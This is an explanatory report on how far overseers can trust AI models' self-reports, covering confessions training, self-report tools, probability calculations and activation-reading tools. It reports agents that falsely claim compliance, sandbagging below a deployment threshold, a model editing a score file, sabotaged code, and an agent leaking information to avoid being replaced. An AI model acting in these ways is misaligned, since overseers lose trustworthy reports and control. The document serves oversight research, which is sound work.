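One experiment on risk-taking could address most of these problems. It would need the following:

1. **A shared starting point.** The model reads one fixed conversation, and researchers intervene only there. Separate copies then continue with a self-report question, a choice or an unrelated question. Asking everything in one copy would let the first answer influence the next.
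2. **Tasks that separate risk from its usual cues.** In at least one game, the cautious option should be the larger number. Researchers should build the directions on other games. The self-report question should offer several answers, because yes-or-no questions can pick up a general push toward "yes", a problem that Zou and colleagues note for reports of injections.
3. **Changes close to normal activity.** Besides steering, researchers should patch in values from ordinary runs in which the model played boldly or cautiously. They should also ablate the same components without steering, to see whether the model normally relies on them.
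4. **A record of side effects.** Each test should cover several doses, both signs, random directions and meaningful directions unrelated to risk. Researchers should score every reply for coherence, length and other behaviors. The method of Ong and colleagues can help choose which ones, since it correctly forecast the direction of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as major.
5. **Measures that can move.** Before the main test, a plain instruction should shift both self-report and play. Researchers should also decide in advance how small a change counts as none, and collect enough data to detect anything larger.

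Context would be the likely cause if the gap disappeared when both questions followed the same conversation. A shared representation would be the better explanation if patches from ordinary runs changed self-report and play together, and ablating the same components weakened both. The evidence would support separate representations if one patch changed only the self-report, another changed only the play, and combining the patches could push self-report and play in opposite directions.

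## What follows for oversight that relies on self-reports

Overseers already rely on models' self-reports, so they can't wait for experiments like that one. They question models after a task, count how often models mention being tested, interview models about their welfare, and train models to admit misconduct. Each practice is informative only under certain conditions, which differ from one practice to another.

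### Where overseers use self-reports now

Anthropic asks Claude to assess the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which adds a short instruction after Claude's response. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

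These assessments mostly concern the user's request, which is in the text. To make them informative, the model must recognize harm and be willing to report it, but it needs no special access to its own states. False positives still matter if harm is rare. If, hypothetically, 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, Claude would correctly flag 780 out of a million conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about 7% of the flags would be correct. This is presumably why the assessment includes a priority score.

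AI agents also write a report at the end of a task, and users may read little else. The report reveals misconduct only if the model has registered that it broke a rule and this affects what it writes. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did so. Many other reports described the forbidden action without calling it a violation, which helps only a reader who knows the rule. In this sample, the reports were least informative for the models that most needed oversight. The six models with the most frequent violations disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, while the other six did so in most of theirs.

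In system cards, the documents published with new models, developers often report how many responses mention a test. A low count is reassuring only if a model that recognizes a test usually says so. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but identified more of them when asked.

Welfare interviews have the most demanding requirement, which is that the model's answer must depend on the state it describes and not just on how training has taught the model to talk about itself. The interview must also leave that state largely unchanged, but asking for a rating can alter it. Researchers have no direct way to estimate how often such answers are wrong.

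### What an admission or a denial is worth

To see how much an overseer can learn by asking, suppose that 20% of models act on a hidden motive. Suppose also that these models admit it 40% of the time when asked, and that the other models falsely admit to one 2% of the time.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and 80 of those report it. Of the other 800, 16 falsely report one. Then 80 of the 96 reports are true, so a report raises the probability of a hidden motive from 20% to 83%. Of the 904 models that report no hidden motive, 120 have one, so a denial lowers the probability only to 13%.

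If further training cut true admissions to 5%, a denial would leave the probability at 19.5%, close to its starting value. The table adds two more invented cases.

| True admissions | False admissions | Probability after an admission | Probability after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| 5% | 2% | 38% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 83% | 19% |
| 90% | 2% | 92% | 2.5% |

In the third row, training has reduced true and false admissions in the same proportion. An admission is as informative as it was at the start, but overseers would see only 12 among 1,000 models instead of 96. The last row shows why developers want to train models to admit more, since a denial is good evidence that a model lacks the motive only when nearly every model with the motive would have admitted it.

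An admission is also less likely to be true when the motive is rare. If only 1% of models had the motive, only 17% of admissions would be true at the rates in the first row. Overseers usually have to estimate these rates from models in which researchers planted a motive, but a motive that arises in ordinary training could be easier or harder for a model to admit.

### Training models to admit misconduct

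OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write *confessions*. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions its answer should have followed, analyze whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or judgment calls. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a separate reward model scores only the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

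In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including any in which the model followed instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke them. To use two hypothetical rates, the model would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

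Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a false confession would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average when the grader accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually support an honest confession by showing exactly how it cheated.

OpenAI tested this idea with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to print the required count after each sentence regardless of the true length. The grader became worse at spotting wrong lengths. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet the model confessed to wrong lengths more and more often, eventually in nearly 100% of cases.

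The argument is weaker for denials. A specific admission is easy to check, but a denial such as "I followed every instruction" can be as hard to check as the original answer. If a model misbehaves in a way that the grader can't detect, a false denial may get as much reward as a true one.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the misbehavior had happened. The trained model may simply check its work more thoroughly, which would still help overseers but wouldn't show that training can make a model reveal what it would otherwise hide.

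Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which measured *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The prompt stated that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model reported that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

Overseers might want to learn from a confession both what the model did and why. The act is in the transcript, so the model can find it by rereading, as any other reader could. The motive may not be written anywhere, in which case the model would have to use information from its own earlier activations to report it. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can attend to those activations. They ask whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's, but had not yet tested this.

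They also gave a monitoring model the confession, the written reasoning, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which is again a question about causes. Confessions also cover mainly what overseers thought to ask about, whereas written reasoning can reveal problems nobody anticipated. But confessions still worked when the model answered without written reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models write down less of their reasoning.

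*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes training agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave, so that overseers don't have to ask afterwards. Across 15 test environments, the rate of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never called the tool when they had done nothing wrong. No single defense withstood prompts optimized against it, but combining the tool with a separate monitor worked better than either alone.

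Another approach is to train models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-answering. *Spilling the Beans* reports that models trained this way also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in agent tasks. However, the training conversations include false answers for the model to admit, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the model then makes more factual mistakes on similar questions.

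### Is the report tied to the cause or only to the output?

Kocielnik and colleagues treat self-reports as weak evidence, open to tampering, because their steering could make models describe themselves as cautious while still playing boldly. If later training had the same effect, deliberately or by accident, a model could pass a questionnaire about risk and remain as reckless as before. Their evidence comes from small models, but the warning seems to apply to any broad questionnaire whose answers nobody has checked against behavior.

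The J-space experiments support a more hopeful view. Reports and multi-step reasoning both drew on the J-space, which suggests that if a dangerous act requires deliberate planning, the concepts in the plan should be available to report. This wouldn't apply to misconduct that has become routine, but planning a deception in an unfamiliar situation probably isn't routine.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples that fit this inference. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-lens readout as the model typed the false values. Another example is a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests, the readout contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the code looked unremarkable, while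 nothing similar appeared for an unmodified model.

In both examples, though, the researchers found the words by reading activations, not from the models' own reports. A model can have a concept available to report and never report it, especially if training has discouraged it from doing so. A model could also learn to carry out a frequent kind of misconduct without using these concepts, much as it can continue Spanish prose after its representation of "Spanish" is swapped out. Some unwanted influences may never become part of a plan, as when a model's values bias its estimates in favor of a good cause even though its reasoning includes a promise to be accurate.

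Training can also create a link between report and behavior, whether or not one existed before, but it may link only the outputs. Lee and colleagues train the model to report covert misconduct through a tool call, and they say that their method doesn't try to make the model honest or change its goals. That may be enough for an overseer who only wants to catch the misconduct. But a model that makes the call out of habit in familiar situations might not make it in an unfamiliar one, and the call doesn't show why the model acted.

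The best evidence against a purely superficial link is that the link extends beyond the training cases. Lee and colleagues trained their agents on misconduct that a prompt had told them to commit, but the agents also reported unprompted misconduct, such as leaking confidential information to stop an executive from replacing them. A stronger test would intervene on the activations behind the misconduct. If weakening those activations also reduced the reports, even when the visible transcript stayed the same, the reports would depend on more than the output.

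### Reading activations instead

If a model might not report a state, overseers could try to read the state directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that this is becoming urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

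*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or easy to understand. A false statement could remain if it helped the second copy rebuild the activation.

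The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed those using baseline methods, and some succeeded even without the misaligned model's training data. These results support using the descriptions to generate leads, but they do not give an error rate for a single description, which an overseer would need before acting on it alone.

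An overseer using an activation oracle, by contrast, can choose the question. Activation oracles also require fairly little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single high-end GPU or the equivalent, and that the oracle could then examine fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training.

But oracles have many of the faults of the reports they might replace. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list made-up answers and vagueness among their problems, and found that better training improved their capabilities only marginally. Oracles are also hard to evaluate because an activation contains information about the text that produced it. An oracle could reconstruct the text and guess the answer from it, as a reader might, so a correct answer could reveal nothing beyond what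 the transcript already shows.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's negative answer, like a model's denial, does not rule out that a concept is present. Oracles were also unreliable at predicting the test-marking symbol in Donnelly and colleagues' model.

Some of these problems are easier to manage in an oracle than in the model itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested oracles on models that had learned a secret word but did not write it. When an auditor could list the possible words, the best-calibrated method was to have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to answer freely, measuring agreement among twenty sampled answers worked best, and five known examples were enough to tune this method. Possible hidden motives are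 much harder to list than possible secret words, so agreement among sampled answers is probably more relevant to oversight.

Readouts based on the J-lens are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text contribute mostly noise to the average Jacobian. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens.

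Probing a model's activations doesn't always predict its behavior better than asking the model. In the experiment with forbidden ingredients, Agarwal also trained probes to predict which ones the model would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a prediction based on each ingredient's average. The model's own answers about what it would use were right 87.8% of the time. The question closely resembled the task, so this result may reflect a well-chosen question more than the model's access to its own states.

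### Checks for overseers

Before relying on a model's self-reports, overseers can test them against its behavior. They need cases where they know what the model did, such as agent tasks with complete logs, including runs with and without misconduct. They can then measure the share of violations the model admits and the share of clean runs in which it falsely reports a violation, which are the two rates the probability calculation requires. Rates for one kind of misconduct may not apply to another, so a good record of admitting broken formatting rules is weak evidence that the model will admit hidden motives.

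A small test can miss a high rate of false reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made no false reports of compliance in *Unfinished-Bench*, but it had only 5 violations to report, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 50% at the 95% confidence level. Qwen 3.8 27B made no false reports across 10 violations, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 31%.

Overseers should also repeat the tests after each stage of training, including stages unrelated to reports. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often.

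Tiny differences were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, only the way the computer divided each batch of examples varied, which should affect the calculations only through rounding. Admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85%. Another test resumed training ten times from the same model, saved halfway through training, with different random samples each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten resulting versions admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. A developer who tested one version and released another could therefore be badly wrong about the released version's honesty, even if the two performed equally well.

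The main model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but admission rates also varied widely in a 32-billion-parameter model prompted to report failures. Penalizing the small model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed attempts made its reports more consistent, but also made it somewhat worse at the puzzles.

Finally, overseers should vary the wording of their questions, because a model that admits a habit under one wording could appear not to have it under another. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which used 14 models with planted habits, confession rates varied greatly with the habit and with which of three questions the researchers asked.

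Repeated denials from one model are weaker evidence than they seem, because its answers aren't independent. If they were, five denials would lower the probability of a hidden motive from 20% to about 2%, using the rates in the first row of the table. But if some models with the motive always admit it and the rest always deny it, denials after the first don't lower the probability any further. Rewording the question then helps only if it gets some of the models that hide the motive to admit it.

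Asking a model more questions also creates more chances for a false report. In the same experiments, a control model with no planted habit reported specific and alarming goals, such as maximizing engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question. Overseers should therefore also test every version of a question on a model they know has no hidden behavior to report.
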